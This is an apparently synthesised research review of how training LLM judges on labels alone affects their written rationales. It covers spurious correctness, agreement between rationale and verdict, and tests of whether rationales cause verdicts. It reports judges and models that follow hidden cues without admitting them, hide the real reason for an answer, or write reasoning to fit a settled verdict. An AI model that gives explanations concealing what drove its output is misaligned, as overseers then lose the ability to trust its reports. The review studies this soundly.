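| Spurious correctness | HelpSteer3 (human reviews) | RewardBench 2 (label only) | PPE-Preference (label only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
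| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

RewardBench 2 is an easier test, which could explain its low rates of spurious correctness. But all four models had their lowest accuracy on PPE-Preference. Gemini 3 Pro was right on only 62.7% of comparisons there, less than the other three, yet it had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness. The simplest explanation is that it recognizes its own way of reasoning. The agreement among the other models may partly reflect a style of argument that language models share, as well as objective reasons.

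Reference measures can also give very different impressions of the same judges. On HelpSteer3, *R-Align* finds that the strongest models miss the decisive factors in roughly one in eight correct verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues use reviews from the same dataset and report that even the best models recover only about 40% of the human reasons. Both findings can be true because a rationale may include the main point but omit several lesser ones. A Rationale Consistency of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the rationales are wrong, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people's reasons would match.

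### A reader who cannot see the verdict

To find out whether agreement changes during training, a researcher could remove the verdict from each rationale and have a reader infer which answer the judge preferred. The reader may choose A, B or neither. Agreement is the share of judgments in which the inferred answer matches the judge's verdict. This method needs no reference, and hiding the verdict prevents it from making the reader lenient toward a vague rationale.

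The third option matters because it separates vague rationales from ones that contradict the verdict. In Con-J's human grading, mean consistency fell from 2.91 to 2.87. Either problem could produce that fall, as in the invented counts below.

| Per 100 judgments | Before training | After, if vaguer | After, if more contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale favors the chosen answer | 94 | 90 | 92 |
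| Favors neither | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Favors the rejected answer | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean on the 1-to-3 scale | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.87 |

Several details would decide whether such a test works:

- Many rationales end by announcing the winner. The reader could copy that sentence and ignore the rest, so the researcher should score each rationale with and without it.
- The reader should not see the two answers. If it did, it could work out the better one for itself, and its choices would match the verdicts more often as the judge became more accurate. That could hide a real fall in agreement.
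- Some rationales make little sense without the answers. For these, the researcher could show the answers but also record what the reader chooses without the rationale, and measure the shift, as PEX does.
- Every checkpoint should judge the same items, with the order of the answers randomized.
- People should read a sample of rationales from the first and last checkpoints, to see whether the reader's error rates have changed.

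Comparing the inferred answers with the human labels as well would show how often the rationale is right when the verdict is wrong, and the reverse. Both rates are needed to tell whether a judge gains accuracy by overriding bad rationales.

The test would also need many judgments. Detecting a rise in disagreement from 5% to 7% with the usual 80% probability would take about 2,200 judgments per checkpoint, treating the checkpoints as independent samples. Using the same items at each checkpoint could reduce that number. With 100 items, as in Con-J's human grading, the test would reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 17% or more.

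None of the judge studies described here used this design. Zhao and Daumé come closest with PEX, which hides the prediction from the reader. But their reader is the model that wrote the explanation, it sees the review, and the task is detecting fake reviews. Ye and colleagues gave rationales from Con-J's checkpoints to an untrained judge, then compared that judge's verdicts with the human labels. They would have come much closer to measuring agreement if they had compared those verdicts with Con-J's own and accounted for what the untrained judge would have chosen without the rationales.

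## What happens to rationales when models are trained on labels alone

In 2026, two teams compared judges' rationales before and after label-only training. Both measured reference match, meaning how closely the rationales matched reasons from people or another model. The studies that measured whether rationales agreed with the model's own answers tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos, not judges. None of these studies repeats the Con-J test, which graded how well one judge's rationales agreed with its verdicts at several points in training.

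### Less evidence and more praise

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges on labels alone, using GRPO and two passes over the HelpSteer3 data. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, matched the judges' reasons to the human ones and tagged flaws in individual reasons.

| | Untrained | After label-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% |
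| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| Reasons that name a criterion without evidence | 4.8% | 32.7% |
| Flaw: praises one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% |
| Flaw: about style only | 3.8% | 26.2% |
| Flaw: impossible to check | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Flaw: vague claim of correctness | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| Flaw: vague claim of relevance | 1.1% | 10.2% |
| Flaw: non sequitur | under 1% | under 1% |
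| Flaw: contradicts another reason | under 1% | under 1% |

The trained judge recovered about a sixth fewer of the human reasons on HelpSteer3 and nearly a third fewer on creative writing, which was not in its training data. Chance in the selection of test items is unlikely to explain these drops, which are roughly 3.5 and 3 standard errors if scores on single comparisons have a standard deviation of about 0.25. But each figure comes from a single trained judge, and another training run might give a different result.

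The style of the reasons changed much more than how well they matched the human reasons. The share of reasons that cite evidence fell by half. If only those reasons could match a human reason, the HelpSteer3 score should have dropped to about 12%, but it dropped only to 21%. Either most of the lost evidence-citing reasons were ones the human reviewers had not given, or the grader gave some credit for generic remarks.

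Some of the measured drop may also come from how the team built the human lists. The team had GPT-5 split the reviews into separate points and told it to keep only problems and ignore neutral statements. A judge that switches from criticizing the losing answer to praising the winning one can therefore lose credit even if it noticed the same difference.

One of the paper's examples shows this. A user asks for a list of moves for the game character Valencia Inferno. The human reviewers complained that Response B leaves out a section on unique abilities, gets the name of the setting wrong and formats its lists inconsistently. The untrained judge wrote that A has the section and B omits it, and got credit for one of the three points. The label-only judge wrote that A has all the required sections, including unique abilities, and got no credit. Its rationale is less helpful to a reader, but the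 judge had almost certainly noticed the difference.

One-sided praise isn't always empty. Of the reasons, 62.0% praise one answer and 45.4% cite evidence, so at least 7% do both. In the prism problem, "Answer 1 divides correctly and gets 6 decimeters" would be a good reason even though it counts as one-sided praise.

The other example shows a more serious loss. The user wants to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports. According to the human reviewers, Response A recommends an option that does not exist, and Response B recommends one that is missing from the official documentation. The untrained judge and the label-only judge both wrongly said that A's option was real. The untrained judge also pointed out that B gave no evidence that its option exists, but after training on labels alone, the judge no longer raised this doubt.

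### Whether those rationales still support the verdict

In both examples, all five reasons favor Response A before and after training. A reader could easily guess the verdict from the reasons alone.

The flaw rates give the same impression. Non sequiturs and contradictions, the two flaws closest to a disagreement between rationale and verdict, stayed rare while the other five rose steeply. But the rates are per reason, so they could hide a small change in whole rationales. If 0.6% of reasons are non sequiturs and each rationale has five reasons, up to 3% of rationales could contain one. Also, neither tag compares the reasons with the verdict, so a rationale could give five compatible reasons for A, followed by a verdict for B, and receive neither tag.

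The rise in one-sided praise suggests such cases were rare. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it without making a real comparison. Only a causal test could show whether the decision comes first. But if they are right, the rationales should almost always agree with the verdicts.

Con-J's low-scoring rationales praised both answers or criticized both, without taking a side. Both papers report that training on labels lowered "consistency", but they seem to describe different changes. Con-J became slightly less committal, while the Qwen team's judge took sides more readily and gave less evidence for its choices.

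The training methods also differed, which may be part of the reason. Con-J learned through DPO from free-form rationales, some of which the model had written to support a given verdict. The Qwen team's judge learned through GRPO and had to list separate reasons, which may lead to more one-sided points than writing a paragraph that compares two answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues counted how often a judge's rationale contradicted its verdict, but report the count only for judges trained with a rationale reward. The same count for the untrained and label-only judges would have come close to testing whether the Con-J result holds for a second judge.

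Another gap in the comparison is that the grader scored only the judge's list. The judge probably reasons at length before writing it, since the paper's settings mention a "thinking process" and allow 12,000 tokens of output. It could have kept checking carefully in that earlier text while putting less care into the list, whose content did not affect the reward. That would help explain how the judge learned to pick right answers about as well as one trained with a rationale reward, even though its stated reasons got worse. It would also mean that a user can learn less about the judge's actual reasoning from the list than before training.

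### Right verdicts with worse reasons

*R-Align* tests accuracy and rationales on the same comparisons, so it shows more directly how label-only training affects both. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO. They used public preference data on general, math and code questions, along with the HelpSteer3 training set.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage before and after training. Spurious correctness is a percentage of the correct verdicts, and the last column is a percentage of all comparisons.

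| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right, with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
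| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

Spurious correctness rose in five of the six rows, but the two judges tell rather different stories.

The 8B judge's spurious correctness is best described as roughly unchanged by label-only training. On HelpSteer3, it fell by 1.2 points while accuracy stayed the same. Clearly distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would take about 13,000 correct verdicts in each of the two sets being compared, if the sets are independent. The 1.3-point rise on RewardBench 2 is no more convincing.

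On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge also improved in absolute terms. Its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, with about 3.7 points coming from right verdicts with matching reasons and 2.8 from right verdicts without them. Spurious correctness rose only because the new right verdicts had matching reasons less often than the old ones. This unbalanced improvement fits Wen and colleagues' view that rewarding right answers also makes good reasoning more common.

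The 14B judge does not fit that view, because its rationales got worse, as measured by spurious correctness, while its accuracy barely rose. Spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark, and a 7-point rise is detectable with only about 400 right verdicts on each side. On RewardBench 2, the share of right verdicts barely changed, but a net of about eight in every hundred comparisons went from a right verdict with matching reasons to a right verdict without them.

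Wen and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers GRPO on the training questions, not PPO on new ones. It also predicts only a weak push toward correct reasoning when there are two possible verdicts, so other pressures could easily be stronger. For example, a judge can learn to write "more detailed and better organized" without checking anything, because the phrase fits many winning answers.

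Spurious correctness may have risen more in the 14B judge because it started lower. Before training, it was between 4.5 and 8.3 points lower than in the 8B judge. Afterward it was higher on two benchmarks and only slightly lower on the third. Label-only training seems to have removed the reasoning advantage that the 14B judge had from its size, though two judges are too few to establish a pattern.

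HelpSteer3 deserves the most weight of the three benchmarks because only its references draw on human reviews. The two judges' results also split most clearly there, with one judge's score rising 6.9 points and the other's falling slightly.

*R-Align* and the Qwen team's paper support each other less than two unrelated studies would, because both teams trained Qwen3 models, used HelpSteer3, and told their graders to reject vague reasons. If label-only training makes Qwen3 models write in generalities, both measures will detect it. The same effect may not occur in judges built on other models.

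### Why stronger models still give better reasons

Across different models, however, more capable models usually have lower spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, it was 44.8% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, both 2025 models. Wang, Liu and colleagues likewise found that, across 19 models, more accurate models generally recovered a larger share of human reasons.

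Stronger models can write better rationales even if training on labels alone makes a given model's rationales worse. Two models can differ in size, pretraining data and nearly everything else, and a stronger one notices more of the errors that human reviewers notice. Comparing one model before and after label-only training keeps nearly all of this the same and changes only the training. The Qwen3 judges show both effects. The untrained 14B model gave better rationales than the untrained 8B model, but its rationales got worse when it was trained on labels.

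Size does not guarantee good reasons either. RRM-32B, an earlier judge trained with reinforcement learning to predict preference labels, had the highest spurious correctness of any model in the comparison on all three benchmarks, including 59.0% on HelpSteer3. Its accuracy was about the same as Qwen3-14B's. Training may have contributed to the problem, but the comparison does not include the model that RRM-32B started from, so we can't tell how much. RM-R1-Qwen-32B, also a specialized judge of the same size, had a rate of only 32.9%.

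*R-Align* also argues that reasoning at length before the verdict lowers spurious correctness. Three of the four pairs in its results support this on HelpSteer3:

| Model | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 29.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is the exception on all three benchmarks, and the paper's discussion doesn't mention it. Its thinking version gave slightly more accurate verdicts but worse reasons than its non-thinking version. Label-only training produced the same combination in the 14B judge, but this may be a coincidence, because the two DeepSeek versions differ in more than one respect.

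### Agreement in models that answer questions

The closest parallel to the Con-J result comes from *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning*. The team started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and video, that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They trained it with GRPO on about 9,200 questions, half about videos and half about images. The reward covered the answer and the format, with a small bonus for correct answers of moderate length, and did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

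GPT-4o mini then marked whether each reasoning text was consistent with the final answer. The reasoning corresponds to a judge's rationale, and the answer to its verdict. People repeated the check on 50 responses each from MathVista, which contains math questions about images, and MMVU, which contains expert-level questions about videos.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, accuracy | 68.0% | 70.4% |
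| MathVista, agreement | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| MathVista, agreement according to people | 88% | 82% |
| MMVU, accuracy | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| MMVU, agreement | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| MMVU, agreement according to people | 86% | 82% |

Agreement fell modestly in all four comparisons. In the human comparisons, it fell by three responses out of 50 on MathVista and two on MMVU. These drops are similar in size to Con-J's, where human grades imply that two to four more ratings in every hundred fell short of full marks after training. In *Prioritizing the Best*, by contrast, mismatches rose by 13 points within 80 training steps, so the effect evidently varies considerably between setups.

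On MMVU, agreement fell but accuracy did not rise, so the model can't have traded agreement for accuracy there. The same data and reward may have helped with image questions but only disrupted the model's existing behavior on video questions.

The paper also breaks down the mismatches between reasoning and answer for Video-R1-7B, a related model from another team. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a right answer. So the answer was right in only about 12% of the mismatches.

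When Video-R1-7B's reasoning and answer conflicted, the reasoning was usually right. That is a problem for the idea that models gain accuracy by overriding bad reasoning, since the answer should then usually be the correct one. The model's accuracy on MMVU was 62.9%, but the breakdown implies that its reasoning was correct for nearly 79% of the questions. The gap is so large that the grading may have been too lenient in judging the reasoning correct. Even so, it suggests a different failure, in which the model works out the right answer and then picks the wrong option.

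The option letters may be part of the problem. In a second test, the team kept a response's reasoning, shuffled the answer options and asked the model to answer again. Before GRPO, the model gave the same answer for only 31.4% of the MMVU questions. Reasoning in the fine-tuning data often ended with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and after shuffling, that letter could belong to a different option. GRPO raised the rate to 49.8% and roughly doubled the rates on two other video tests, from 5.9% to 10.4% and from 12.5% to 25.6%. GRPO therefore made answers more stable under shuffling even though it lowered agreement, another case of two "consistency" measures moving in opposite directions.

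Some mismatches may also be due to chance. Wang, Huang and colleagues measured how much completions of a single math thought vary, and their results imply that one of two completions would be right and the other wrong about 19% of the time. A model that varies this much will sometimes follow good reasoning with a bad answer even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. A judge has less opportunity to do this because it has only a verdict left to write after its rationale.

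### The same reward with very different agreement

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with label-only GRPO on 6,000 questions about first-person videos of everyday tasks. The model sees the task so far and picks the next action from several options. The wrong options come from the same video, so the model can't simply look for an action that suits the scene. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.3% on familiar kinds of video, and from 31.3% to 46.7% on new tasks in new settings.

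They then had GPT-4.1 check whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, and found that it did in only 57.9% of responses. In one example, the reasoning suggests moving a golf ball to the tee, but the model answers that the next step is to hit the ball with the club.

Chen, Ge and colleagues say that label-only training often makes the reasoning less coherent with the answer, but they give no agreement rate for the model before training, so their figures don't show a fall. A model that gets 38% of the questions right might already have written a lot of reasoning that didn't support its answers. The standard is also strict. Reasoning that describes the scene accurately but reaches no conclusion would fail it, so the remaining 42.1% are not all contradictions.

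A set of variations on this training is more useful for the Con-J question. They all used the same right-or-wrong reward and differed only in the penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. In standard GRPO, the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, while some variants use a copy that is slowly updated toward the model during training.

| Penalty | Accuracy, familiar videos | Accuracy, new tasks | Agreement |
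|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, frozen copy | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| Slowly updated copy | 54.7% | 49.4% | 60.0% |
| Updated copy, high-accuracy responses only | 55.1% | 49.2% | 61.7% |
| As above, with separate terms for reasoning and answer | 54.8% | 47.5% | 76.8% |
| No penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |

Agreement ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% even though the reward stayed the same. Removing the penalty raised agreement by 12 points and also improved accuracy. Label-only training therefore has no fixed effect on agreement, at least for this model, and any single figure a study reports also depends on the rest of its setup. Each row is probably a single run, but a 19-point range is hard to attribute to chance.

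The team's explanation is that a penalty on every token falls mostly on the reasoning, which is far longer than the answer. If a response has 200 tokens of reasoning and two tokens of answer, 99% of the penalized tokens belong to the reasoning. The model can then change its answers with little penalty but has to keep its reasoning close to what it would have written before training. In the golf example, the early steps of the reasoning do resemble the untrained model's.

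This is one way answers can improve faster than the reasoning. In the idealized calculation, the same penalty did not reduce agreement. Real training could differ because the easiest change may be to the last few tokens.

Judges have the same imbalance, with perhaps a hundred tokens in the rationale and one in the verdict. Con-J's DPO loss also uses a frozen copy of the model, though differently. One could test whether the effect carries over by training several judges on the same labels with different penalties and measuring how often each judge's rationale agrees with its verdict.

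### Starting models and wrong labels

The starting model also matters. Rahman and colleagues define "faithfulness" as how far a model's steps logically support its final answer, which is close to agreement. They find that faithfulness before reinforcement learning predicts whether a model will generalize or merely memorize its training problems, while the variety of its outputs does not. Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models throughout training but generalized less to new problems.

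The results on eight science questions resemble those on math. Llama came within 1% of its highest training reward after 61 steps and had gained 1.8 points on a hard science test by then. A Qwen model with extra math pretraining took 268 steps to get that close and had gained 14.5 points.

In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the answers to up to 90% of the training problems. Llama's training reward on math followed nearly the same curve whatever the share of corrupted answers. Sound reasoning would rarely lead to a corrupted answer, so the model must have earned its reward on those problems by writing faulty reasoning or giving answers that its reasoning did not support. Its performance on new problems got worse when at least half of the labels were wrong.

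Judges train on many preference labels that a careful reader would dispute. When a label is wrong, a judge that reasons well and follows its reasoning gets no reward, but it can earn one by arguing for the worse answer or by contradicting its rationale. Such labels directly reward disagreement between rationale and verdict, most often on close comparisons, where people are least reliable. Con-J's mathematics data probably had relatively few wrong labels, because a second person checked each choice and most of the problems had a definite answer. Data from creative writing or general chat would have more, and Ye and colleagues did not grade Con-J's rationales on creative writing.

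## Whether the rationale produces the verdict

A judge that works out its verdict from its rationale should rarely contradict itself. If it reaches the verdict some other way, the rationale might still match, because language models are good at defending whatever position they are given, but it also might not. Training on labels alone might make a judge rely less on its rationale to reach a verdict, which would be one explanation for the falling agreement in Con-J.

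Most judges' verdicts probably depend partly on their rationales. A judge may favor one answer before writing anything when the comparison is easy, but may need to work through the arithmetic first when it is hard. Tests of causal dependence therefore measure how often, or how strongly, verdicts depend on rationales.

### What each possibility predicts

Researchers have used several tests, and the two possibilities predict different results for most of them.

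| Test | Verdict comes from the rationale | Verdict is settled first |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rationale | Many verdicts change, and accuracy usually falls | Little changes |
| Swap in a rationale for the other answer | Verdict switches | Verdict stays |
| Edit the evidence in an answer | Rationale changes, and the verdict follows it | Verdict can change whatever the rationale says |
| Plant an irrelevant cue | Cue affects the verdict through the rationale | Cue affects the verdict directly |
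| Measure agreement | Close to 100% | Anything from low to 100% |

Replacing the judge's rationale with a contrary one is the most direct test, because only the reasons change. The other tests are easier to run, but their results are more open to interpretation.

### Which comes first on the page

Some judges write the verdict first, so their rationales can't have influenced it. Con-J writes its rationale first, so dependence is at least possible.

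*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that, for judges that reason in text first, the probability of the verdict token doesn't reveal when the judge decided. By the time such a judge reaches the verdict field, its prose has already stated an answer, and the verdict token copies it. After the judge writes "so A is better", the probability of A will be close to 1, whether the preceding analysis led to that sentence or was written to justify it.

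*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) altered the internal activations of 41 judge models and found that the verdict first flipped at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. This locates the decision within the network but doesn't show at what point in the written rationale the model reaches it.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives a clearer sign that a model can write its evaluation to fit a verdict. The models assessed pieces of reasoning and tended to excuse flawed steps when the final answer was valid. When the researchers replaced the activations for a valid answer with those for an invalid one, the models made fewer excuses in their written evaluations. A judge comparing two math solutions could likewise identify which final answer is right and then find merit in the steps that led to it.

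### Removing the rationale

Ye and colleagues trained a version of Con-J that gave only verdicts. It was about as accurate as the full version on ordinary test items, so they also compared the two versions after training on deliberately biased data.

In each math item, the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. GPT-4o added a misleading pattern to a share $\gamma$ of the training items. For the format bias, it rewrote the preferred answer in a more conversational format and the other in a more formal one. For the length bias, it appended a rephrased version of the preferred answer to the original, which added length but no information. A judge could then do well in training by rewarding format or length. The adversarial test reversed the pattern, so that the wrong answer had the favored format or the extra text.

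On the adversarial test, the version without rationales did significantly worse once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.2 for format or 0.33 for length. On ordinary items, the two versions performed about equally well. Rationales therefore seem to help when the training labels reward a shortcut, even if they make little difference otherwise.

This could happen in at least two ways. Con-J might check the arithmetic in its rationale and use the result for its verdict, in which case the verdict would causally depend on the rationale. Or learning to write rationales might change what the model learns about the answers. Ye and colleagues prefer an explanation of the second kind, in which rationales give the model something to learn besides the biased label. That benefit could persist even if the trained model's verdict didn't depend on its rationale.

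The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compares two judges with different training. A better test would have one trained judge answer with and without a rationale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, did this with a model that compares actions instead of answers.

The model reads about a simulated household task and two possible next actions, reasons about them and picks one. It was trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for choosing the action an expert had taken, 0.1 for any other valid action, and a penalty of 0.5 for a response in the wrong format. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so this was close to label-only training.

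On 400 new pairs, the trained model chose the expert's action 86.5% of the time with reasoning and 80.75% without it. The difference is a net 23 pairs, or a little over two standard errors, assuming the two sets of choices are independent. Reasoning helped, but the model still chose correctly on most pairs without it.

### Swapping in a contrary rationale

Liu and colleagues also inserted a plausible but wrong rationale in favor of the other action, and compared the trained model with the original.

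| Response to a wrong rationale | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |
| Chooses the expert's action | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Does neither | 16% | 21% |

Before training, the model nearly always followed the rationale or failed to give either action. After training, it chose the right action about half the time, even though it had just read an argument against that action. This is close to a direct measurement of $\beta$, the chance of a right verdict after a rationale that favors the wrong answer. $\beta$ rose from about 2% to 51%, and label-only training was expected to raise it.

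Liu and colleagues reasonably present this as a strength, since a judge shouldn't be swayed by bad arguments. But the same ability lets a model contradict its own rationale. The result doesn't show that this happens often, because the experimenters supplied the inserted rationales, which may have been easier for the trained model to reject than its own mistakes. Also, if the model added a correction before choosing, its full reasoning would still agree with its choice.

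In a masked diffusion model, a verdict can be settled early and still depend on the rationale. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied fact-checking with this kind of model, which fills in blanks across the whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Researchers can therefore fix the verdict and have the model fill in the justification, or fix the justification and have it fill in the verdict.

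When researchers held a model's verdict at a wrong answer, 44% of its justifications contradicted that verdict and supported the right answer. In another 37% the model defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% it invented facts. The researchers then gave the corrupted justifications back to the model and had it fill in only the verdict. The verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. In normal use, the model committed to a verdict within the first few steps, wrote a justification, and then kept drawing on it.

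Ordinary judges can't revise earlier text in this way, so the result may not apply to them. Still, the 44% is a reason not to assume that a model will always write a rationale to suit its verdict.

### Planting a cue

Another approach is to add something irrelevant to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, we might expect an honest rationale to mention the addition.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to paired answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

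On creative writing, swapping the dates shifted the judges' choices by 9 percentage points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 71 percentage points (Claude 3 Haiku), generally toward the text labelled as newer. Four of the six judges never mentioned the dates in their rationales, and the other two mentioned them in 1% and 5% of theirs. On factual explanations, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their rationales, but the other four never did.

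Newer judges are still open to this kind of influence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which had judges assess the work of AI agents, even a deliberately weak cue turned an average of 11% of correct verdicts into wrong ones. The rate ranged from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 14% for Qwen3-235B.

*Faithful or Fabricated?*, published in May 2026, uses a more elaborate test of judges' explanations. The judges were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, which compared pairs of summaries. In most pairs, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model. Two human annotators checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a judge had little reason to prefer either summary.

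The researchers varied the labels but kept the texts fixed. The judges saw no labels, labels crediting Summary 1 to a language model and Summary 2 to an older extraction program, the same labels reversed, or meaningless badges. In a fifth condition, the judges saw the reversed labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the original labels. In the simplest setup, the judge gave a verdict and then a short explanation. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred Summary 1.

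| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Reversed labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels changed many verdicts even though the texts stayed the same, but it is hard to tell how the labels influenced the judges. All five judges still preferred Summary 1 when the labels were reversed, although favoring whatever was credited to a language model should have moved them to Summary 2. The paper describes this result as almost no influence from the reversed labels in its main analysis, but as strong influence in its appendix.

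The study also looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same but the labels changed. It reports an average "drift" of 0.75 to 0.81 between the two explanations, where 0 means identical. These figures are suspect because, by the paper's formula, a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is very unlikely for two explanations of the same comparison. They may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Mistral's and Llama's explanations echoed the labels fairly often (about 43% and 25–35% of the time), while those of the other three models did so at most 10% of the time.

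Requiring evidence first made the verdicts much steadier. In a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes with quotations, which it may not edit afterward, scores each summary from the notes and then gives a verdict. When the original labels appeared after the reversed ones, these judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% in the simplest setup. Much of this stability came from ties, which the judges declared for 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs. A tie was usually correct, but verdicts that are nearly all ties show little about how a judge would choose between unequal answers.

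None of these conditions edits the rationale itself. The paper formally defines an explanation as faithful only if it provides no further information about the verdict once the relevant evidence is known. So a judge whose rationale has no influence on its verdict could meet the definition, while one that sometimes writes a different rationale and follows it would fail. The researchers call resistance to cues necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

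### Editing the evidence

Sun and colleagues changed the answers instead of the labels. They made a small edit that changed an important issue in one answer, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. In the prism problem, for example, correcting Answer 2 from 5 decimeters to 6 should remove the complaint about a calculation error from the rationale.

They tested 1,000 edited pairs, before and after training judges to prefer better-supported rationales.

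| | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale updates its assessment | 64.5% | 88.9% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Rationale repeats a claim that is no longer true | 34.0% | 11.1% | 30.5% | 7.3% |

The untrained Qwen judge's two rates add up to more than 100%, so some rationales must have contained both an updated assessment and the outdated claim. After training, both judges responded much more reliably to the content of the answers. This makes the rationales more useful to readers, because a rationale that doesn't reflect an edit doesn't describe the answer being judged.

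But it is not evidence of causal dependence, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it is. In the prism problem, the judge could drop the complaint from its rationale and separately change its verdict because both answers are now 6 decimeters. The two would change together even if neither affected the other.

### When the rationale leaves out the cause

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model follows a cue without mentioning it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, see it as a gap between the reasoning a model follows and the reasoning it reports. They inserted sentences into the private reasoning of three models before they answered questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." One sentence instructed the model to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. A more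 extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason.

The models included the expected item more than 99% of the time without an insertion, but only 7% to 44% of the time with one, depending on the model and the reason given. The private reasoning clearly affected the answer. The researchers then asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Admits the mild reason | Admits the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
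| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The admission rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. After the mild insertion, 44% of its answers still listed the expected item and so had no omission to explain, but the researchers appear to have asked the follow-up question about those answers too. If all the admissions came from the other answers, the rate among them would be about 63%. For the extreme reason, the same correction raises the rate only from 5.1% to about 7%.

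List questions are also easier to influence than comparisons, since there is no correct list and the inserted sentence was closer to an order than an argument. The main lesson for judges is that reasoning can strongly affect an answer even when a later explanation omits it. Many recent judges reason at length and then write a separate rationale for the user. That rationale could be as unreliable as the explanations in this study, even if the earlier reasoning produced the verdict.

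Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an omission doesn't always make an explanation unfaithful. A short explanation can't include everything that affected an answer, so it may be incomplete without being false. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and found that, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention it at least 80% of the time. They then tested that reasoning in other ways.

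One test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small Llama model. The answers that changed depended on having the reasoning, but in many settings most answers stayed the same without it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space. However, 16 samples would produce about the same result if each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint. Someone who reads a single rationale would still usually see no mention of the hint. For two subtler kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference in the smaller models.

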